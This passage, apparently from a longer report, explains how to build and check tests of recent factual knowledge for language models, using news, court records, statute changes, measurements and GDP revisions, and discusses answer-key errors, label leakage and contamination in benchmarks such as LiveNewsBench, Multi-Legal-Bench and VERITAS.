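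Half of each quarter's claims are true, and nearly all of these are machine-written corrections, whose style a model might learn to recognise. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this, but they had only 147 original true claims to compare with 300 corrected ones, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.2's average error was smaller on the corrected claims, but it put a smaller share of them in the right category. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was about the same on both.

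To check the models' scores, people who spoke the language of each claim scored 204 claims by the same procedure. They agreed with the models 97.5% of the time on whether the overall verdict was positive, negative or uncertain, which shows that the models can read a fact-check about as well as a person can. The fact-checker could still be wrong, although a professional who has investigated a claim is probably more reliable than an arbitrary article that mentions it.

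*LiveSearchBench* (2025) is based on Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit. Each entry links two things by a relation, such as "ICLR 2026, country, Brazil" for the location of a conference. A program compares two copies of the database made a few months apart, collects new or changed entries, filters out vague ones and turns the rest into questions. The easiest questions require a single fact, while harder ones combine several clues. The hardest also use a vaguer clue ("a Saudi Arabian club" instead of Al Nassr) and add another step. The program accepts a question only if a database query returns exactly one answer. The researchers made 300 questions from changes in mid-2025 and 300 from changes in late 2021, and five PhD researchers reviewed the entries and reasoning behind them.

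The query is a stricter test of ambiguity than asking a model whether a question seems clear. However, it only covers what Wikidata contains, so a question with two correct answers will seem to have only one if the other is missing from the database. An entry may also be wrong, or it may record an old fact that was only recently added to Wikidata. If an editor adds the birthplace of a nineteenth-century painter in June 2025, the program will treat it as a new fact. One of the paper's examples asks which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. The answer is Cristiano Ronaldo, who had joined Al Nassr by early 2023.

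### One report from start to finish

Here is an invented example. On Tuesday, December 1, 2026, Harlow Bend's seven-member city council votes 5–2 to close the Mill Street footbridge. A reporter from the *Harlow Bend Courier* watches the vote, and the paper publishes her article at 7:40 the next morning. According to the article, engineers found corrosion in 11 of the bridge's 34 hangers (the rods that hold up the deck) and recommend replacing 14. Repairs will cost about $1.9 million. The bridge opened in 1931.

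Neither OKBench nor LiveNewsBench would normally pick up the *Courier*'s article about the footbridge closure. The *Courier* isn't on either list of outlets, and the closure won't appear among Wikipedia's major world events. If a tester adds the *Courier* to the list and feeds in the article by hand, the process can continue, because LiveNewsBench's drafting prompt waives its rule about combining articles when there is only one.

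The tester or the drafting model now chooses a fact. The repair cost is a poor choice because estimates change. The vote won't change, but it is easy to guess, since a motion before seven voting members can pass only 7–0, 6–1, 5–2 or 4–3. The number of corroded hangers is better because it is specific and hard to guess.

The first draft of the question is "According to the article, how many hangers were corroded?" The answer is 11, but someone who hasn't seen the article can't tell which bridge the question is about. Both OKBench's wording check and LiveNewsBench's rules should reject this draft.

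The second draft question is "In what year did the Mill Street footbridge in Harlow Bend open?" The question is clear, and the article supports the answer, 1931. It would probably pass OKBench's automatic check, which covers only wording. But the bridge opened 95 years ago, and a model could have learned the date from a local history page. LiveNewsBench's rules exclude questions that a model could answer from earlier knowledge, so this draft should fail there.

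The third draft reads, "On December 1, 2026, the city council of Harlow Bend voted to close the Mill Street footbridge. In how many of the bridge's 34 hangers had engineers found corrosion?" The model records 11 as the answer. In a multiple-choice version, 14 would be a good wrong option because it also appears in the article.

A second run of the model then gets the article and the question, but not the answer. Both runs produce 11, so the question passes. If the first run had confused the two numbers and recorded 14, the second would probably still have produced 11, and the program would have dropped the question. The question also passes the check against the drafting rules, and a human reviewer finds the number in the article and accepts the question. The tester saves the question and answer with a copy of the article, the date and the model version, and adds them to the next release.

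### Going back to the primary source

Now suppose the engineers' inspection report lists 11 hangers with severe corrosion and another 6 with moderate corrosion. The reporter left out the word "severe", so the correct answer to the finished question is 17. The question has passed every check, but a model that finds the inspection report and answers 17 will lose a point.

For a version of the test built on primary sources, the tester would first have to find the original report. If the program had collected a regional television station's rewrite instead of the *Courier* article, the tester would need to follow its links and credits back to the *Courier*. Finding originals can be hard. In VERITAS, ClaimReview records included the location of the original post in only 13.3% of cases. Rothermel and colleagues had a model search the fact-checks for the missing links, but still discarded about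 half of the reviews because they couldn't retrieve an original. News stories may be easier to trace than social media posts, at least when the later outlet credits the first.

The tester would also record when the fact first became public, which may be before the article was published. In this example, the city posted the inspection report with the council's agenda on November 25, a week before the *Courier* story. A week rarely matters, but an investigative article may draw on a court filing or an audit that has been online for a year, and a model could have trained on that document.

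Finally, the tester would link the question to the inspection report, save a copy and take the answer from there. That means rewording the question, because the report distinguishes two levels of corrosion and the article doesn't:

| What the tester stores | Version based on the article | Version based on the primary source |
|---|---|---|
| Question | In how many of the 34 hangers had engineers found corrosion? | How many of the 34 hangers had engineers rated as severely corroded? |
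| Recorded answer | 11 (wrong) | 11 (right) |
| Source of the answer | *Courier* article | Inspection report |
| Date the fact became public | December 2, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| Saved evidence | Copy of the article | Copies of the article, the inspection report and the agenda page |

The reworded question is about how the engineers rated the hangers, which can be checked in the report. The answer would still be correct if the engineers had missed a corroded hanger.

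Some stories have no public document behind them. Suppose the reporter also learns from two former city employees that a manager ignored a warning about the bridge in 2024, and no other outlet has the story. An exclusive like this suits a test of new facts because it is less likely to be in a model's training data than a widely covered event, which has often been in the news for months. But without another outlet's report to check against, the tester can't easily find out whether the former employees are wrong.

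Waiting for another outlet to confirm the *Courier*'s story through its own reporting would make the answer more reliable, but it would also give the fact time to spread into rewrites and search results, and perhaps into the training data of the next models. Holding the question back for a month, as LiveBench does, leaves time for corrections but has the same drawback, because the article is public in the meantime. The tester could instead ask the reporter to show her notes or recordings in confidence. That would help check the answer without spreading the fact, but she may have promised her sources not to share them, and outsiders would have to take the tester's word that the evidence exists.

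## Can court records and measurements supply the answers?

Court records and measurements are easier to check than a reporter's confidential notes, because anyone can look up a judgment or a temperature reading where fees and terms of use allow it. They also arrive in large numbers with dates attached. But a court file contains accusations as well as rulings, and statistical agencies revise their figures, so a tester has to work out what each record shows.

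### What each court document establishes

Here is an invented US case. Elena Ruiz, a driver, sues her former employer, Calder Freight. She says it fired her for reporting faulty brakes on 14 trucks. The docket, the court's running list of everything filed in the case, leads to these documents:

| Document | Content | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, March 3, 2025 | Ruiz describes the faulty brakes and her firing | What Ruiz alleged |
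| Docket entry, April 7, 2025 | "Answer filed by Calder Freight" | That Calder responded, and when |
| Order, February 12, 2026 | The judge refuses to end the case without a trial | What the judge decided, which was only that a jury should hear the case |
| Verdict, October 9, 2026 | The jury finds that Calder fired Ruiz for her report, and awards her $400,000 | What the jury found under the standard of proof for civil cases |
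| Judgment, November 20, 2026 | The judge cuts the award to $300,000, the legal maximum | What Calder owes, unless a higher court changes it |

The standard of proof is how sure a jury must be before it finds against someone. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil jury can therefore hold someone liable for an act of which a criminal jury acquitted them, and both juries may have decided correctly. A test's answer key is unsound if it treats "not guilty" as proof that the person didn't do it.

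Suppose a model drafts the question "How many of Calder Freight's trucks had faulty brakes?" and records 14 as the answer. The number comes from the complaint, so it is only an allegation. The verdict doesn't confirm it, because the jury had to decide why Calder fired Ruiz, and she may have been wrong about some of the trucks.

A sound version is "On how many trucks did Elena Ruiz allege faulty brakes in her complaint of March 3, 2025, against Calder Freight?" The answer is still 14, and it would be correct even if none of the brakes were faulty. But the complaint has been public since early 2025, so a recent model may have trained on it. To test new facts, the tester could ask how much the court ordered Calder to pay in its judgment of November 20, 2026. The question needs to name the judgment because "How much did Ruiz win?" could also refer to the jury's $400,000, and an appeal court might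 later reduce the amount to zero.

### Settlements that look like defeats

Many lawsuits never reach a verdict. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) examines 102,721 US civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 states. The researchers used a language model to identify how each case ended from its filings and orders. By this count, plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%.

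An earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two-thirds of cases settle. Lera and colleagues attribute the difference to how court records show settlements. The two sides often agree in private, and the plaintiff then files a voluntary dismissal. On the docket, this looks the same as a plaintiff giving up, and the researchers' method counts it as a loss. If two-thirds of their own cases had settled, about 33 of the 44 percentage points of "losses" would be hidden settlements. This is only an illustration, since settlement rates vary widely between types of case, but it suggests that a recorded dismissal is weak evidence of who came out ahead.

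If Calder had privately paid Ruiz $250,000 the day before the trial, the docket might show only that she dropped her case. A tester who asked "Did Ruiz win anything from Calder Freight?" and recorded "no" would then have put a wrong answer in the answer key. The tester could instead ask what Ruiz filed that day, since the docket does show that she filed a voluntary dismissal. The courts' own outcome codes don't solve the problem, because earlier research cited by Lera and colleagues found that they were often wrong.

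Who won a case is also fairly easy to guess, while an exact sum or date is much harder. Lera and colleagues trained a forecasting program on older cases and used it to predict the outcomes of newer ones from the documents filed so far. Its predictions of win, loss or settlement were correct for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time.

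Models sometimes overlook a settlement that is in the case file. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising the files of 100 US civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025, and compared the results with legal experts' summaries using a 26-item checklist. The models did well on simple items such as the filing date and poorly on settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, but its summaries covered only 55% of the checklist details in the experts' versions. Newer models probably do better, but a tester who has a model draft questions from a long case file should still search separately for a settlement or a later order that changes the answer.

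### When the document contains the label

Courts in several countries publish decisions in online registries with labels, such as the type of court and the subject, that could serve as answers for a test. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses these labels to test models on decisions from 2020 to 2026 in the registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Models read the start of a decision, usually the first 6,000 characters, and had to name the type of court, the form of the decision or the subject area. In other tasks, they listed the laws the decision cites or predicted the outcome from the facts alone. Not every registry has the labels for every task.

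The text of a court decision often contains its label. A French decision may begin with "Cour de cassation", the name of the country's highest ordinary court, and a Polish judgment is headed with the Polish word for "judgment". To test how well such wording alone could reveal the labels, Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that uses no AI. It searches the first 1,500 characters for any of the possible labels and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common label if it finds none.

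In one Dutch task, models must distinguish an *uitspraak*, a court's ruling, from a *conclusie*, an advisory opinion by the Procurator General's office. The documents are split evenly between the two kinds. All nine models scored above 99%, but this is weak evidence of legal understanding because the keyword scan got 96% right.

The scan shows that the answer is in the text, but a model may not need it. Ovcharov therefore replaced the label names and their grammatical variants with a placeholder and asked the same models about the same documents again. He did this for the six tasks in which the scan had beaten always guessing the most common label:

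| Task | Most common label | Keyword scan | Scan after masking | Models' median change after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch form of decision | 50% | 96% | 51% | −15.6 points |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 33% | −1.1 points |
| Polish form of decision | 33% | 66% | 33% | −8.3 points |
| Czech form of decision | 50% | 56% | 46% | −15.5 points |
| Lithuanian court type | 25% | 49% | 25% | −14.8 points |
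| French form of decision | 21% | 45% | 17% | −13.9 points |

Masking the printed labels significantly reduced accuracy in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. On the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B dropped from 99.8% to 52.3%, which is close to guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 100% to 99.9%. The gap between the best and worst models on this task grew from less than one percentage point to almost 48.

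The French court-type task shows why the scan isn't enough on its own. The scan got 84% right, yet most models lost very little when the names were masked, so they could evidently identify the court in other ways. Masking has limits too, because the Dutch files still mentioned the Procurator General's office, which identifies a *conclusie* without using the word. Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's losses also came from answering with a paragraph when the scoring program required one word on the first line.

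Ovcharov also checked whether the models had memorised old decisions. He compared accuracy on 4,908 decisions from 2023 or earlier with accuracy on 1,099 from 2025 onwards, matching them by task and correct label. Every model did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memorisation explained the drop, it should be largest for models with training cutoffs before 2025. Llama 3.3 (cutoff December 2023) lost 2.4 points and Llama 4 Maverick (cutoff August 2024) lost 2.1. Both drops are in the middle of the range, so Ovcharov found no sign of memorisation, although the comparison can't rule it out.

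Using newer decisions would therefore have done little to fix this test, because new judgments also have the court's name at the top. As with prior access to a source, this is a flaw only if the tester claims to measure more than the ability to find a fact in a document, such as the ability to classify legal documents. Ovcharov recommends publishing three figures for each task: the score for always guessing the most common label, the score of a scan without AI, and the masked scores of several models. The first two take almost no work to produce.

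A closed-book question can also give away its answer. "Which court decided Cour de cassation appeal no. 25-10.000?" names the court, so answering it takes no legal knowledge, however recent the appeal is.

The registry labels were sometimes poor. On the French form-of-decision task, 165 of the 787 documents had the label "other". At least 112 of these were ordinary rulings of the Cour de cassation, and the models mostly called them rulings. Those answers counted as wrong, so no model scored above 2.4% on the 165 documents. A scoring error in an earlier version of the test had a larger effect, lowering some models' scores by up to 90 points. The Czech labels in the answer key had no accents, so the program rejected answers that spelled *usnesení* (a procedural decision) correctly.

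### Private cases and invented citations

*CaseLaw* (2026) is a private test of how well models answer questions about Canadian court decisions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, made it with Jurisage, a legal technology startup. CaseLaw v2 has 300 validation questions and 104 test questions. Each question comes with one or more decisions, and a model may have to choose the best precedent for a situation, quote the passage that defines a term, or calculate a figure.

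Vals AI says the decisions came after the models' training cutoffs. That may not be true for the newest models, because the company was already running the test in November 2025 and was still adding models in May 2026. Vals AI also argues that licence terms keep case law out of training data, but outsiders can't confirm that for these decisions.

Keeping the questions private also makes the results hard to interpret. By May 2026, Grok 4.3 led with 79.3%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 73.4% and GPT-4.1 with 69.9%. The much newer GPT-5.5 scored 66.2%. Vals AI has since retired the test as "saturated", a word testers normally use when models are close to the maximum. Scores could have stopped below 80% for reasons including difficult questions, errors in the answer key and faulty grading. GPT-5.1, which came second, has graded the answers since November 2025 and may have favoured its own style. Chance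 could also explain some of the ranking, because with 104 questions the 95% margin of error on a score of about 75% is roughly eight points either way.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), researchers at Princeton University, used court records to check ChatGPT's accuracy without writing factual questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The drafts contained more than 8,000 citations of court cases, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

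A US case citation gives the name of the case and its location in a published series of decisions. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and location didn't match. For example, one draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* About 25% of the citations by the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so part of the increase may come from harder citations.

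This design suits a continuing test very well. Each model produces its own citations, so there are no fixed answers to leak, and a lookup shows whether a cited case exists. But the lookup doesn't check what the case says, so a citation to a real case would count as correct even if the judges never held what the model claims.

Checking the rest of a citation is harder, partly because the records are incomplete. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs. It found every non-existent case and 97.1% of mismatched names, but only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the work by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, attributes this to free databases, which often leave out the official page numbers. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its recall of 82.8%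 and F1 score of 60.5% (a measure that combines recall with precision) imply that only about half of the citations it flagged had planted errors.

Some of those alarms were useful. GPT-5 found more than ten real mistakes in the briefs, which were written before ChatGPT, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d". AI has since made the problem worse, and Liu and colleagues count over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. A brief is a primary source for what the lawyer argued, but a tester has to open the earlier decision to check what that court decided.

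### Laws that change

Legislation is another official record that testers can use, and each amendment creates a new fact with an exact starting date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a program to pick sections of six German statutes and compare successive versions. A Gemini model confirmed that a change affected someone's rights or duties, then wrote a short legal case in which the old and new versions lead to different answers.

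In one case, a tenant receives notice to leave and objects by email on February 20, 2025. The landlord says an objection needs a handwritten signature. That was the rule until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 1, 2025, so the objection is valid. In another case, the older law applies. A police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful because the law that lets police decide in such cases did not take effect until that August, so a model that applies today's law gets the case wrong.

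Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 of these questions and accepted only 312, or 45%. In some rejected questions, the amendment had changed only the wording, or both versions led to the same result. Others had legal errors in the answer. The 55% rejection rate is much higher than the 15% for news questions in LiveNewsBench, even though a model had already screened the amendments. Legal questions probably need more expert review than news questions.

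Prior and colleagues also report that Germany has no official machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so they took the text of the law from buzer.de, a private website. Their answer key therefore depends on unofficial copies of a primary source.

For 115 questions, the correct answer depended on an amendment after November 1, 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the two models tested. The table shows how often each model got full marks for the outcome:

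| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| With sections of law from the right date | 83% | 83–87% |

The closed-book scores overstate what the models knew. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any closed-book question. Claude declined to answer 22 times, while ChatGPT always answered. A tester who scored only the conclusions would have credited ChatGPT with knowing about amendments that it almost certainly did not know about.

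Web search can also bring up the wrong version of a law. On 113 questions that needed a single older provision, the newer ChatGPT-5.2 got 50% of outcomes right without search and 47% with it. When given sections of law from the right date, it got 73%. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages, which would make answers about the past less accurate. Testers can address this by putting a date in every legal question and saving the version of the law that applied on that date.

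### New values from a familiar series

Measurements avoid many of these legal complications. Grid operators and weather services publish new numbers every hour, and no model can have been trained on tomorrow's numbers. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines whether such a test is new in any way beyond its date. The paper studies forecasting programs trained on series of numbers rather than chatbots, but its result also matters for factual tests.

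The researchers compared 13 forecasting methods. Four were classical statistical formulas, three were models trained on each dataset, and six were models pretrained on huge collections of other series. The researchers gave each method data up to January 1, 2026, and used it to predict the values that followed. All six pretrained models had come out before that date, so none could have been trained on the later values.

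The data covered visits to Wikipedia pages, weather, air quality, the Danish electricity grid and the European Central Bank's exchange rates. The researchers fixed the rules for choosing series before they saw any results. Depending on the data, a method had to predict the next 48 hours, 14 daily values, 13 weeks or 8 months.

To compare series with different units, they used the mean absolute scaled error:

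MASE = (average size of the forecast errors) / (average size of |*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋ₘ| in the earlier data)

Here *x*ₜ is the value at time *t*, and *m* is the length of the usual cycle, such as 24 for hourly data. The bottom of the fraction is the average error from repeating the value one cycle earlier, such as using yesterday's noon temperature to predict today's. Lower scores are better.

| Data | Series | Best classical method | Best pretrained model | Reduction in error |
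|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia visits, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 25.8% |
| Wikipedia visits, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.073 | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia visits, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.620 | 16.9% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.043 | 12.5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.895 | 12.6% |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.155 | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.390 | Not significant |

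Pretrained models ranked first for Wikipedia visits, weather and air quality. For electricity, a classical formula called Theta ranked first, although its lead over several pretrained models was not statistically significant. For exchange rates, no method was detectably better than repeating an earlier value.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first looked for an explanation in the series themselves, but neither the strength of the regular cycle nor the amount of noise matched the pattern. The models' training data matched it better. Google's TimesFM models had trained mostly on Wikipedia page visits, about 100 billion data points up to late 2023, and the largest gains were on Wikipedia visits.

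Wikipedia visits may suit every pretrained model. To check, the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against each other on the same series, so that the difficulty of a series affected them all. The TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places better than Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on other data. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it rests on one company's training data. On monthly visits, the newest Chronos model ranked slightly ahead of both TimesFM models. The evidence therefore suggests that familiarity helps, but doesn't show how much.

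Still, the reasoning applies to factual tests. Suppose a tester asks every month for the latest inflation rate in the same ten countries. Although each answer is new, a model trained on years of these figures can roughly predict the next one. A high score might then reflect familiarity with inflation tables, and the same model might do much worse on an inspection report from Harlow Bend. Testing with different kinds of sources would help reveal this, but using newer inflation figures wouldn't.

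### Forecasting a value and stating a recorded one

The same question can test either recall or prediction, depending on when a model's training ended. For example, a model can answer "What was the euro's exchange rate against the dollar on January 15, 2026?" from memory if its training data includes that day. A model whose training ended in November 2025 can only predict the answer, even though the rate is now on record.

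A forecast and a recalled fact also need different scoring. A good forecaster will rarely predict a number exactly, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how far off each prediction was. For a recorded value, a tester would normally want the exact figure, with an allowance for rounding. If the allowance is too wide, a model can pass without recalling the fact. Exchange rates often move only a few percent in two months, so a two-month-old rate would probably count as correct under a 5% margin.

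Percentage margins also fail near zero, because 10% of zero is zero. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi met a similar problem with MASE, which divides a model's error by the typical change in the series. One Danish region has almost no hydroelectric power, and its recorded output was zero apart from a single tiny reading. Its typical change was therefore near zero, which gave two models errors in the tens and hundreds of millions. That series raised their average error for the whole electricity group about a millionfold, until the researchers removed it. A margin that combines a fixed amount with a percentage is safer, like the "five cents or 10%" rule for company earnings in FinCutBench.

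### Readings, reconstructions and estimates

The answer to "What was the temperature in Copenhagen at noon?" depends on the source. A weather station records the temperature at one spot. A reanalysis is a reconstruction that scientists make by combining many observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. It gives a value for every square on a map, including squares without a station. The square that covers Copenhagen also covers some of its surroundings, so the two figures may differ by a degree or more even if no one made a mistake.

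Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used reanalysis data for both weather and air quality, and they point out that it is smoother than instrument readings. This could make a forecasting test easier, since smoother series are usually easier to predict. For a factual question, a reanalysis is a primary source for its own estimate but not for what a thermometer showed. The question should name the station or dataset and the time zone.

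Besides keeping a dated copy of the data, a tester can let others repeat the download. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish their download scripts, the time of each download, and a checksum, which is a short code that changes if the file changes.

Agencies routinely revise economic statistics after publication. Statisticians estimate a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, from surveys, tax records and other data rather than measuring it directly, and they publish a first figure before all of the data has arrived. On October 29, 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth for July to September at 3.4%. The bureau raised this to 4.3% on November 25 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised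 to 4.3%* (2026), new data on investment and consumer spending accounted for the change, and a third estimate is due on December 23.

A tester might first write "How fast did the US economy grow in the third quarter?", with the 2026 figure of 4.3% as the answer. The question doesn't give a year, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) also reported 4.3%. A model that had no data on 2026 could give the 2025 figure and be marked correct.

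Adding "of 2026" fixes that, but the question still doesn't say which estimate it means. A model that had read only the October release would answer 3.4%, which was the official figure for almost four weeks. The current answer may also change again, as these earlier revisions show:

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.3% (December 23, 2025) | 4.4% (January 22, 2026) |
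| October–December 2025 | 0.7% (March 13, 2026) | 0.2% (November 25, 2026) |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% (October 29, 2026) | 4.3% (November 25, 2026) |

The 4.4% comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026), and the 0.7% comes from its *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The 0.2% comes from a chart accompanying Brown's article. Because the 0.7% was a second estimate, a tester who waits for a second estimate still can't assume the figure is final.

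The question should also say "annual rate", because US agencies report how much the economy would grow over a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. An annual rate of 4.3% means growth of about 1.1% in the quarter itself, since 1.043 to the power of ¼ is roughly 1.011. Many other countries report the quarterly figure, so a model could reasonably answer 1.1% if the question didn't specify which rate it meant.

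Revell (2026), in *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*, identifies the November figure as the second estimate, which is the last detail the question needs. The finished question is: "According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' second estimate, published on November 25, 2026, at what annual rate did US real GDP grow in the third quarter of 2026?" The answer is 4.3%, and the December release will not change it, because the question is about what the agency published on November 25.

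A model could still confuse the two years and be right by chance. A 10% margin would make this more likely, because it would accept anything from about 3.9% to 4.7%, which includes both of the 2025 figures. The tester should require the exact figure to one decimal place, and could also ask for the advance estimate. A model would then need both 3.4% and 4.3%, in the right order, and the 2025 figures wouldn't help.

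## Is a question about an event after the training cutoff really unseen?

Models correctly answer a fair number of questions about events after their training cutoff without looking anything up, even though testers generally assume these questions are unseen. Some answers are easy to guess or work out, and some "new" facts have been public for years. Some answers also leak, especially when a model can search the web.

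### New claims that models can already check

Fact-checking tests such as VERITAS add new claims each quarter so that models can't have seen them in training. To examine how well this works, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English-language claims from the last quarter of 2025 for *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, each with an article by a professional fact-checker, and tested six models on them. Four of the models have stated cutoffs between October 2023 and August 2025, and the other two have no stated cutoff.

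Each model wrote its own fact-checking article about every claim from stored knowledge. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the statements of evidence from this article and from the fact-checker's, and a program paired them off, one to one, in the way that gave the highest total similarity. The score for the claim is

*s* = (total similarity of the pairs) / (number of statements from the fact-checker)

Suppose the fact-checker gives four pieces of evidence and the model gives three, and the best pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is then 2.4 / 4 = 0.6.

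He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. METEOR compares words, with a threshold of 0.25. The other two measures compare meaning, using models that turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and their threshold is 0.6. A claim that reaches all three thresholds counts as potentially contaminated for the model being tested. This rule flagged 17.09% of the claims for GPT-5.2 and 29.30% for Qwen3.5, with the other four models in between. Either meaning-based measure alone would have flagged 36% to 56%.

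### Inference and old knowledge are not leaks

Under this definition, a claim is contaminated if the model's stored knowledge matches the fact-checker's evidence. The model doesn't need to have seen the claim or the fact-check. He and colleagues give four examples that the method flagged for all six models:

- Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 that required emergency rooms to treat anyone, regardless of immigration status (true).
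- An English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep (true, in 2022).
- UK residents over 60 can claim a free TV licence for life (false).
- Barron Trump announced a 2028 Senate run (false).

The first three claims circulated in late 2025, but the facts behind them were much older, and a model could have learned them from ordinary news and reference pages. The claim about Barron Trump was new. A model can still reject it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age for senators, 30. (Strictly speaking, this shows only that he couldn't serve, since someone can announce a campaign without being eligible, but it is a good reason to doubt the claim.)

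He and colleagues want to know how well a system finds evidence, and a model that already has the evidence can skip that step. But a test of factual accuracy should give credit for correctly describing a 1986 law or applying an age limit, so "answerable from earlier knowledge" would be a better label there than "contaminated".

The differences between models also suggest that the method mostly finds old knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's training ended almost two years before GPT-5.2's, yet the method flagged more claims for GPT-4o-mini (23%) than for GPT-5.2 (17%). If it were mostly finding leaks of late-2025 material, it should have flagged more for GPT-5.2.

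The estimate is also imprecise. To set the 0.6 threshold, the researchers had two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking label 180 of the claims. The two agreed with each other on 97.8%, but the meaning-based measures matched their final labels on only 75.6% and 82.2%. The match on other claims is probably lower, because the researchers chose the threshold that best fitted these 180. The paper doesn't give the share that the two people labelled contaminated. If it was 25%, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 75% of the time.

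The better of the two measures flagged 38.5% of all claims for GPT-5.2, and it disagreed with people 17.8% of the time. The true share would be about 21% if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 56% if every one was a miss. Requiring all three measures to agree should reduce false alarms but add misses, and nobody checked the combined rule against human labels. The range of 17.09% to 29.30% is therefore much less exact than it looks.

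### How much do known claims raise a score?

He and colleagues then ran each model in DEFAME, a fact-checking system with web search. All six models did better on the claims flagged for them than on the rest. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the difference between a model's accuracy on all claims and its accuracy on unflagged claims alone:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on other claims | Points added overall |
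|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% | 3.2 |

The paper's main figure is an inflation of up to 11.34 points in Macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough evidence), so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for each verdict is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision, *P*, is the share of the model's uses of that verdict that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of claims with that verdict that the model identifies.

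The 11.34 points are the gap between Gemini 3 Flash's Macro-F1 on flagged claims (61.22%) and on the others (49.88%). Since most claims weren't flagged, the effect on a published score would be smaller. For accuracy, the effect is one to three points. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were not statistically significant.

Flagged claims may also be easier. He and colleagues found that the two groups were similar in topic and style, but they didn't compare difficulty. On flagged claims, Qwen3.5 made fewer searches that explored a new side of the topic (0.89 per claim, against 1.24 on the others). It may have learned where to look during training, or the evidence may have been easier to find.

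Strict filtering would be expensive. Only 154 of the 901 claims, or 17%, stayed below every threshold for all six models.

### Guessing the news without the internet

Answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess than verdicts. Zhang and colleagues ran nine models without internet access on the 200 human-approved questions in LiveNewsBench. The models got between 3.5% (Qwen3 8B) and 21.5% (GPT-5.2) right. On FreshQA, whose questions stay the same, GPT-5.2 without internet access got 72.2% right overall and 47.4% on the questions whose answers change fastest.

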